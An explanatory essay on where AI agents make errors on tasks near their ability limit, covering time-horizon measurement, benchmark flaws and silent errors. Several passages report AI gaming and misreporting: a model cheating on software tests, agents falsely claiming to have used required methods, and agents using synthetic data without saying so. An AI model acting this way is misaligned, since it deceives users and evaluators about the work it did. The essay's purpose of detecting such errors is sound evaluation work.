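# Where AI systems make errors on tasks near the limit of their abilities

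## What it means for errors to concentrate near a system's limit

AI systems now do work that analysts, programmers and researchers used to do, such as querying databases, writing and running code, searching the literature and drafting reports. A given system completes some of this work every time, never completes some of it, and completes the rest on one attempt but gets it wrong on the next. Errors in this middle range tend to concentrate in certain kinds of task, at certain stages of the work, or in certain ways of reporting the result. People who rely on such a system benefit from knowing where these errors concentrate, because they don't have time to check everything.

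### Agents, runs and limits

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. For example, a model acts as an agent when a sales manager asks it for a whole quarterly report and it queries the database, writes the code for the charts and drafts the text. A chatbot that only polishes a paragraph for the manager is not acting as an agent. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. If the manager dislikes the report and has the agent start again from scratch, that is a second run.

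Every run leaves a *run record*: the messages, tool calls, code, data and logs, as well as the final report. Research papers often call the sequence of steps a trajectory. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 trajectories of agents that answer hard questions by searching for evidence, and they treat each one as a record of the agent's decisions. A reader can see from the record which claims the agent adopted, on what evidence, and where it used them again. The step that spoils a result is often an early claim that later steps build on without anyone rechecking it, and the finished report may give no sign of this.

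A system's *ability limit* is the range of difficulty in which it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile accounts. It always succeeds with one month of a small shop's accounts, and never with five years of accounts from a group with subsidiaries in three currencies. With one year of a mid-sized firm's accounts, it succeeds in six runs out of ten, so that task is at its limit. The agent makes few errors on tasks well below the limit, and the bookkeeper soon learns not to give it tasks well above the limit. At the limit, the same system produces both good and bad results on the same task, and they can look alike.

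### Errors, failures and what a reader can see

An *error* is a wrong step, claim or omission in the work. A *failure* is a run whose result does not meet the task's standard. For example, an agent preparing a memo on a court deadline might misread the filing date. If it corrects the date before finishing, it has made an error but the run still succeeds. If the wrong date ends up in the memo, the run is a failure.

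Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Failure as a Process*. They examined 1,794 runs of coding agents that worked at the command line and found at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of their research agents' successful runs. Part of the gap is probably because Zhao and colleagues count errors that the agent later repaired, while Wang and colleagues leave out mistakes from which the agent recovered. Under either rule, counting only failed runs would miss many errors.

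Tasks also differ in whether people can establish for certain that a run has failed. A *checkable task* has a result that can be marked right or wrong using a program or an answer key, such as a payroll total that has to match the bank transfers. An *open-ended task* requires somebody to judge the quality of the result, as when a partner reads a draft plan for entering a new market. Two partners may disagree about the plan, in which case the failure rate depends partly on who read it.

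The most troublesome errors are *silent errors*, which leave no visible sign in the delivered result. For example, an agent that adds up a hospital's monthly admissions may skip a ward whose file did not load and still deliver a plausible total and a tidy chart.

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an error stayed hidden for most of the work. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository, the folder in which programmers keep a project and its history. At step 2, its command to move into that folder failed without printing any message, and the agent went on to write every page in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the command to store the pages in the repository's history returned an error message. The mistake at step 2 was the run's *decisive error*, meaning the earliest error without which the run would have succeeded. If the instructions had not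 required the command at step 23, the agent could have delivered a website that looked complete but was in the wrong folder.

### Why a failure rate does not locate errors

Most published scores for AI systems are success rates over a set of tasks, and they show little about where the errors are. In an invented example, a consultancy tries two agents, System A and System B, on the same 100 tasks of four types.

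| Task type | Tasks | Failures, System A | Failures, System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet analysis | 40 | 16 | 37 |
| Literature search | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Drafting letters | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Scheduling | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| All types | 100 | 40 | 40 |

System A and System B each fail 40 of 100 tasks, so they would tie in a ranking by score. System A fails 40% of the tasks in every type. It fails twice as many spreadsheet analysis tasks as tasks of any other type, but only because there are twice as many of them. System B fails 37 of the 40 spreadsheet tasks and 3 of the other 60.

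Suppose the firm has staff time to check only 40 of the 100 results. With System B, it should check the 40 spreadsheet analyses. Its staff will then catch 37 of the 40 failures, and 3 bad results will reach clients. With System A, task type doesn't help the firm choose which results to check. Checking any 40 will catch about 16 failures, and about 24 bad results will reach clients. The firm could also stop giving spreadsheets to System B. System A has no such task type to exclude, so the firm would have to check everything, run each task more than once or look for a better system.

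*Error concentration* means that errors occur more often in some task types, stages or cases than expected from the number of opportunities for error there. System A has 16 failures on spreadsheet tasks, which is what an even spread of 40 failures over these tasks would produce. System B has 37, so its errors are concentrated there.

Real systems are less tidy, but similar near-ties do occur. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, on the same tasks in the same simple software framework. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 35%. They then looked for the cause of the decisive error in each failed run. The agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it in 49% of GPT-5's failures and 64% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The remaining failures came from missing knowledge or skill, or from obstacles in the computing environment.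 A routine that made the agent reread its instructions would presumably have had more failures to prevent with Claude Sonnet 4. But each of these shares is based on fewer than 60 failed runs, and chance alone could produce a good part of the difference. A cluster therefore needs a statistical test before anyone acts on it.

Errors can also concentrate at one stage of a task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts the failed runs of web-research agents by the earliest stage at which an error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, about 78% of the failed runs went wrong during exploration, before the agent settled on a reliable direction for its search. A different stage dominated on other question sets, so the pattern of errors on one kind of task may not hold for another. The sorting rule also favours early stages, because a run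 that went wrong during exploration is not counted again for a bad synthesis later.

The number of opportunities for error matters for stages as much as for task types. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied spent many of their steps retrieving information, so errors had many chances to occur there. When the researchers divided the errors at each stage by how often that stage appeared, retrieval had a relatively low error rate, and the rates were much higher where the agent made a decision or finalised its answer.

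### The consultant experiment of 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known demonstration of this unevenness in professional work, a randomised experiment with management consultants. The paper was released as a working paper in September 2023, and the final version was published in March 2026. The "jagged frontier" is the irregular boundary of what a model can do, so two tasks that look equally hard to a professional may lie on opposite sides of it.

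The experiment involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. After a practice task without AI, each was randomly assigned to one of three conditions: no AI, the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or the same GPT-4 plus brief training in writing prompts. Of these, 385 worked on a new shoe for a neglected market, with 18 subtasks ranging from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could handle this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher. Some sources, including the review *AI and jobs* (2025), still cite a gain of 40%, based on the 2023 working paper.

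The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most room for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 missed them. Answers could be checked because only one recommendation was correct. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. The training evidently did not prevent these errors and may have done harm, although the difference between the two AI groups is statistically weak.

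The same case also produced silent errors, which a client could not have detected from the quality of the argument. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored each recommendation for clarity and coherence on a ten-point scale, and they gave higher scores to the ones that consultants had written with AI. Even among the wrong answers, the AI-assisted ones scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than the unassisted ones.

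The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, and used only one such case. The result shows that using AI can greatly improve performance on some ordinary tasks in a profession and sharply reduce it on another, but it does not show how common such losses are. The experiment also measured people working with a model, rather than the model's own errors. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the loss to consultants trusting the model's analysis too much. That explanation fits the high score of the group without AI, which shows that consultants could solve the case themselves, but the experiment did not vary trust separately.

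Newer models have superseded the GPT-4 of 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that the frontier "is not fixed". METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates that this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The strongest models now reach their limit on tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes how well such figures carry over to ordinary work. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and argues that the length of task models can manage is far shorter when the work is real and messy.

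AI systems can now do much harder tasks than before, but their abilities remain uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a report on METR's November 2026 update, notes that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar split in two case studies, where agents debugged code and managed their computing resources without help but lacked the judgment to see what would make a research result valuable.

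### The order of work

The search for errors has to start with tasks near the system's limit, which it completes only some of the time, because tasks it always or never completes reveal little about what separates good runs from bad ones. Evaluators then have to check both the delivered results and the run records, since a silent error may be visible only in the records. Next, they have to divide the number of errors in each task type or stage by the number of opportunities for error there. Otherwise, a stage with many opportunities will look more error-prone than it is.

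The next questions are where errors occur in scientific research, mathematics and professional work, and whether the system gives any signal when it has failed. The last is how the system compares with skilled people, who also make errors in this work. If a human reviewer tends to miss the same cases that the system gets wrong, the review will catch fewer errors than the reviewer's own success rate suggests.

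## Finding the tasks that a system only sometimes completes

To find tasks near a system's limit, an evaluator can measure how long each task takes a skilled person, run the system on the same task several times, or ask experts to predict how well it will do. METR's time horizon is based on human working time. Other researchers have used METR's published data to test how well that measure works.

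### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A programmer needs eight hours for one of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies.

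METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to do most of these tasks against the clock. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. It then ran each agent about eight times on every task, and a program marked each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each agent's results:

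p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human working time, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and h and b are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by exp(b). In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies these odds by about 1.8.

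For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so b(log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. The difference between the two logarithms is 3.42, so b is about 0.41. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and the curve gives a success rate of about 43%.

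The agent's success rate falls only seven percentage points between a task of under five hours and one of eight hours. On the same curve, it falls to 20% at about 52 hours, which is longer than any task METR had. The range in which Opus 4.5 sometimes succeeds therefore runs from about half an hour to more than a working week, and knowing that a task falls in that range doesn't help an evaluator much.

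### A constant rate of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain the fall. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. Its success rate then has a half-life:

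p = 2^(−t/h)

If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if tasks consisted of many steps in a row and failing any one step meant failing the whole task.

This formula has only one number to fit, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord judged that ratio, 0.25, close enough given the noise in the data. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

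### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The gap means that Opus 4.5 fails on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict from its 50% horizon. One possible reason is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For example, an agent might often misread a task at the start but rarely make mistakes later if it starts correctly.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord came to share this view and accepted another researcher's analysis, which adds a second number, k, to the formula: p = 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, and most were around 0.6.

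But differences between tasks can produce the same gap, even if the failure rate on each task never changes. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. Averaged over all tasks, success falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours. The ratio of these two times is 0.22 instead of 0.32.

If the mix had different proportions, with 30% of tasks having a half-life of 20 minutes and 70% a half-life of 10 hours, its 80% horizon would be very close to Opus 4.5's 27 minutes and its 50% horizon very close to Opus 4.5's 289 minutes. The table compares this invented mix with METR's curve and the constant failure rate.

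| Task length | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Mix of two task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% | 64% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% | 23% |

Which explanation is right matters a great deal for locating errors. In the mix with half-lives of 1 and 16 hours, the agent completes about half of all three-hour tasks, but 88% of those with the longer half-life and only 12% of the others. The failures are concentrated in one type of task, but an evaluator who saw only the average would conclude that three-hour tasks in general were at the agent's limit.

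Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of METR's form could come entirely from a mix of tasks with constant failure rates. It could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent goes on. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 0.09 times its 50% horizon, so its curve cannot show which explanation is correct.

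Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they tend to agree if tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao used this agreement to re-examine METR's data and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggested that it rises. In the newer data, this finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. It also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that runs of the same task are independent. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. It gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall, but only weak evidence that they rise.

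The shape of the curve could also account for part of the gap. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is in this range. When success barely changes with task length, a small error in the estimated success rate causes a large error in the estimated horizon.

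The estimates are also noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours 8 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, which would have explained the gap between its horizons. But its estimated k was similar to other models', which puzzled him, and he suggested that there might be too little data on any one model.

### How human success falls with task length

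METR also recorded how often its professionals succeeded, and Ord compared them with the agents. The professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, but his formula squares it.) The later analysis that Ord accepted put k at about 0.37 for people, which predicts 22% at 12 hours. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a k of 0.6 would succeed on about 9% of 12-hour tasks.

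People may be better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, so one bad step would be less likely to make a long task fail. But Ord also pointed out that the human figures pool people of different ability. If some rarely fail and others often do, the pooled success rate will fall slowly even if each person fails at a constant rate. The human curve is therefore open to the same objection as the AI curves, and it doesn't show that people recover from errors better than agents do.

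### Where human working time stops being a good guide

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

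METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026. Only five of them are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" on this set, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

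METR has since turned to other tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, too few to fit a reliable curve. One was a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations. Newsroom America reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original ones.

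The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. For the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had measured times for only 5 and used estimates for the rest. The measured times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. A firm that compares a published horizon with its own staff's times will therefore expect too much of the agent.

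Length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI system. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, common features of real work that test tasks often lack. For example, a task is messier if resources are limited, the situation changes while the agent is working, or the problem is new. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Over time, though, their success rates improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. The researchers also noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

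How easily a task's result can be checked also affects how reliably a system completes it. A program can score every task in METR's original set. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In the November evaluations, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that calls for judgment. A programmer might need two hours to write a function that passes a set of tests, and the same time to decide which of several faults in a live system to fix first. An agent might well complete the first task every time and the second only occasionally.

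In some fields, the time a task takes humans predicts so little about whether a model will succeed that a time horizon has no useful meaning. METR excludes a set of tasks from its main comparison if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. Below that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a similarly weak link between human time and success on video-understanding tasks.

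### Running the same task several times

Running a system on the same task several times shows directly whether it completes the task only sometimes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. These tasks should have been close to GPT-5's limit, since its time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results only on the remaining third.

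Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, across 26 AI systems. This happened for 83% of the combinations of system and task, compared with the 60% or so expected if tasks of equal length were equally hard. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore often comes from a mix of tasks that the system nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails.

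An evaluator who picks tasks by length alone will waste much of the effort on tasks well above or below the system's real limit. Running each task several times avoids this, but a handful of runs can mislead. METR now runs each task six times. A system that completes a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding on all six runs, so it will often appear never to fail. Six successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level.

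Repeated runs also take more time and work. Running every task in METR's full set six times means more than a thousand runs, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete an evaluation, partly because people have to check suspicious runs. Outside a test set, someone also has to judge each result, which may take an expert hours for a single open-ended task. The extra runs can also show whether the system makes the same error every time.

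### Asking experts for a forecast

Expert forecasts are much cheaper, and evaluators already use them to estimate how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks in METR's current data, because METR had no valid measurements for them. Such estimates can be consistently too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, includes experts' estimates of how long an engineer would need for each problem. When METR had contractors do some of the easiest problems, the contractors took longer than the experts had estimated.

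The difference arose partly because the experts had imagined an engineer who already knew the code. But the choice of times affects the results. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on SWE-bench Verified appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They think this is partly because the low estimates for easy problems make weaker models' horizons look too short and later progress look too fast.

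An expert who estimates that a task takes four hours is judging human work, which the expert knows well. To predict whether an AI system will complete the task, the expert also has to know where the system's abilities differ from a person's. The consultant experiment of 2023 showed that these differences can vary from task to task within one profession.

Evaluators can check such forecasts with little extra work. Before the system is run, each expert writes down its probability of success on every task. If an expert gives 70% to 20 tasks, the system should succeed on about 14 of them. An expert whose forecasts prove accurate can then help choose tasks from a much larger pool. Forecasts and human working times can both narrow down the candidates, but the evaluator still has to run each chosen task several times to find out whether the system completes it only sometimes.

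## Detecting the errors in results and in run records

After finding tasks that a system completes only sometimes, an evaluator has to find the errors in its runs. Automatic tests take the least work. Having an expert review each result, or comparing the agent's report with the files it left behind, takes more. Tracing a failure back to its decisive error takes the most, because somebody has to follow the run step by step. Each method misses some errors, and tests and reviewers also reject some correct work.

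### What automatic tests miss in software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent receives the description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. A program then runs tests that the project's programmers wrote for the original fix. The tests are quick and reusable, but they cover only what those programmers thought to check. They cannot show whether other programmers can read and maintain the new code.

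METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this kind of grading with a full review by people. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 runs by hand, and none had produced code the project could have adopted as it was.

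| Problem found in review | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were a good guide only to whether the core function worked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the code that had passed, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task. But only four of the reviewed runs had passed, and METR calls its repair times very rough. Both projects also have high standards for documentation and testing that many firms' internal code does not have to meet.

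METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with outside reviewers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that agents using five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 of the problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already adopted. METR did not tell them which changes came from an AI system.

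The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the models' test pass rates. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much of the code that now passed had quality problems, so maintainers accepted only slightly more of its code than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. An evaluator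 who looked only at test results would have missed these differences in quality.

The comparison between AI and human code is uneven because each agent had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

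The 68% figure is also a reason for caution about expert review, because these maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes even though their own projects had adopted every one. Some of their objections to AI-written code must therefore reflect personal standards or the artificial setting, in which they could not run the usual automatic checks. Evaluators who want to count errors should record the reason for each rejection and separate reproducible bugs from complaints about style.

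### Faulty tests and wrong answer keys

A test can also be wrong, producing a false error by rejecting a correct solution or a false success by letting an agent pass without doing the work.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) describes an audit, published in February 2026, in which OpenAI concluded that the set no longer measures progress in the strongest models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model may pass by remembering the fix.

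METR found far fewer false errors. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%. The two groups also checked different things. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. It judged whether a test would reject correct solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether a test had rejected the particular solutions they reviewed.

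The most detailed audit is of *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives a paper's code and data with a short description. It has to get the code running and then answer questions about the output, such as the highest value in a chart. The benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those runs.

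When agents began to score close to 100%, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, checked the 45 tasks by reading the agents' run records. They judged whether the agent had reproduced the paper properly and computed the right quantity, then compared their findings with the grade. If the agent had done both but was graded "incorrect", the fault lay in the task or its grading. If the agent was graded "correct" but had copied or guessed the answer, the task allowed a shortcut.

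They found 15 tasks with errors:

| Type of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the key holds the lowest |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy without naming the test data |
| Grading error | 7 | The agent reports an exact value from a text file, but the key holds a rounded value from a figure |
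| Unsolvable task | 4 | The agent has to download data from an address that no longer works |

Twenty tasks allowed shortcuts, including four of the 15 with errors, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem. One task was to give the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess it without running the paper's code, because the plotting software assigns colours to lines in a fixed order. In another task, the agent only had to count rows in a file that came with the paper.

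These problems were hard to find in 2024, when agents often failed because they could not install compatible versions of the software. Few of them got far enough to give a correct answer that did not match the answer key. One task had produced the same answer in all three of the original manual runs. After several capable agents had failed it for no visible reason, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

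Faulty tasks matter more as a system improves. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks have wrong answer keys. A weak agent answers 40 tasks correctly, including 2 of those 5. The grading program marks 62 tasks as failures, and 2 of these are false failures, meaning correct answers marked wrong. A strong agent answers 97 tasks correctly, including all 5 with wrong keys. The program marks 8 tasks as failures, and 5 of these are false. Anyone looking for a pattern in the strong agent's marked failures would mostly be studying errors in the answer keys.

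Mistakes in answer keys can make errors look concentrated in one area when they aren't. If several keys hold rounded values from figures, agents that report exact values will be marked wrong and seem bad at questions about figures. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the marked failures before looking for clusters among them. Reading some of the marked successes is just as important, because shortcuts appear only among those.

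### Results that look right

Silent errors are a problem for both tests and reviewers. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) looked for them in astrophysics, where many calculations have reference results. They gave 18 tasks to CMBAgent, an open-source system that plans and carries out analyses by itself.

Fourteen of the tasks required a calculation with CAMB, a program that cosmologists use to predict patterns in the oldest light in the universe. The system attempted each task ten times with CAMB's documentation and ten times without it. Rawat and Flek checked separately whether the code produced usable output, whether it used the right input values, and whether the resulting curve matched the reference. They multiplied the scores for inputs and output, so a run with no usable output scored zero.

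With the documentation, the system scored 0.85 out of 1 on average. Without it, the score fell to 0.15, and the most common failure was silent. In about 47% of these runs, the code ran with mostly correct inputs but produced the wrong curve. A check that the program had finished and produced a file of the right size would have missed all of these failures.

Even with the documentation, the errors were concentrated in two tasks. In one, most runs left out a single setting, which made the output wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a separate value for each angular scale but averaged them into one number. These tasks scored 0.09 and 0.02, while most of the other twelve scored close to 1. The documentation did not explain how to handle units or the final processing in these two cases, so the agent had nothing to copy.

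The other four tasks were closer to real research, and the system made up to five attempts at each. One was to use observations of exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. The data can determine the dark energy share but not the Hubble constant, because a faster expansion and intrinsically brighter stars would produce the same observations. In all four completed runs, the system got the dark energy share right. It also reported a value for the Hubble constant as if it had measured it, although the value only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had allowed at the start.

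A reader could easily miss this, because the middle of that range is 70, close to the values astronomers accept, and only the wide uncertainty would reveal the problem. Rawat and Flek describe the Hubble constant as an unauthorised addition by the agent, but their prompt asked for both quantities. The agent's error was failing to warn that the data could not determine one of them.

Repeating the run would not have exposed this error, because every run made it. Repetition would have helped with another task, estimating the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy, where the five estimates differed by a factor of almost 1,000 and none was close to the published value. No run included a warning about its result, so a user who ran the task only once would have seen a single number, stated confidently.

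The calculation tasks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the error rates do not describe current systems. The research tasks had too few runs to give reliable rates for any model. But the study shows which errors an ordinary check misses. To catch the error in the Hubble result, a reviewer would have to know that these data cannot determine it. *ReplicationBench* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. Experts who read the records of agents trying to replicate astrophysics papers could identify procedural errors, but these errors were not necessarily obvious to non-specialists.

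### Comparing the report with the run's own files

Many errors can be found by comparing an agent's report with what it did. In *ReplicationBench*, experts found agents that replaced a prescribed method with a simpler one, or falsely claimed to have used a certain procedure to get their results. Someone who reads only the report is unlikely to notice this, because a description of the correct method looks the same whether or not the agent used it.

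Invented data is a more serious case. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) cites a test in which agents could report failure but still used synthetic data in 55.6% of runs. In 3.2% of runs, they used it without disclosing it. A careful reader of the reports could have found most of these cases, but finding the undisclosed ones would require checking the files. The paper also cites a test in which an agent wrote 222 software tools, 215 of which gave wrong results on every new input. A reviewer who checks only the result of the task a tool was built for can miss such a defect.

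Run records are long, so evaluators increasingly use an *AI grader*, an AI model or agent that judges another system's work. Some AI graders receive only the transcript, the list of the agent's messages and tool calls. Others can also open the code, data and logs, and rerun the code.

Suppose an agent is analysing a survey of 1,200 people. The download stops after 120 responses, and the agent's script writes each one to the table ten times to fill it. The transcript shows that the script ran and loaded 1,200 rows, and the report gives 1,200 as the sample size. A grader that checks only the transcript and the report will find that they agree, but it could see the duplicates by opening the data file.

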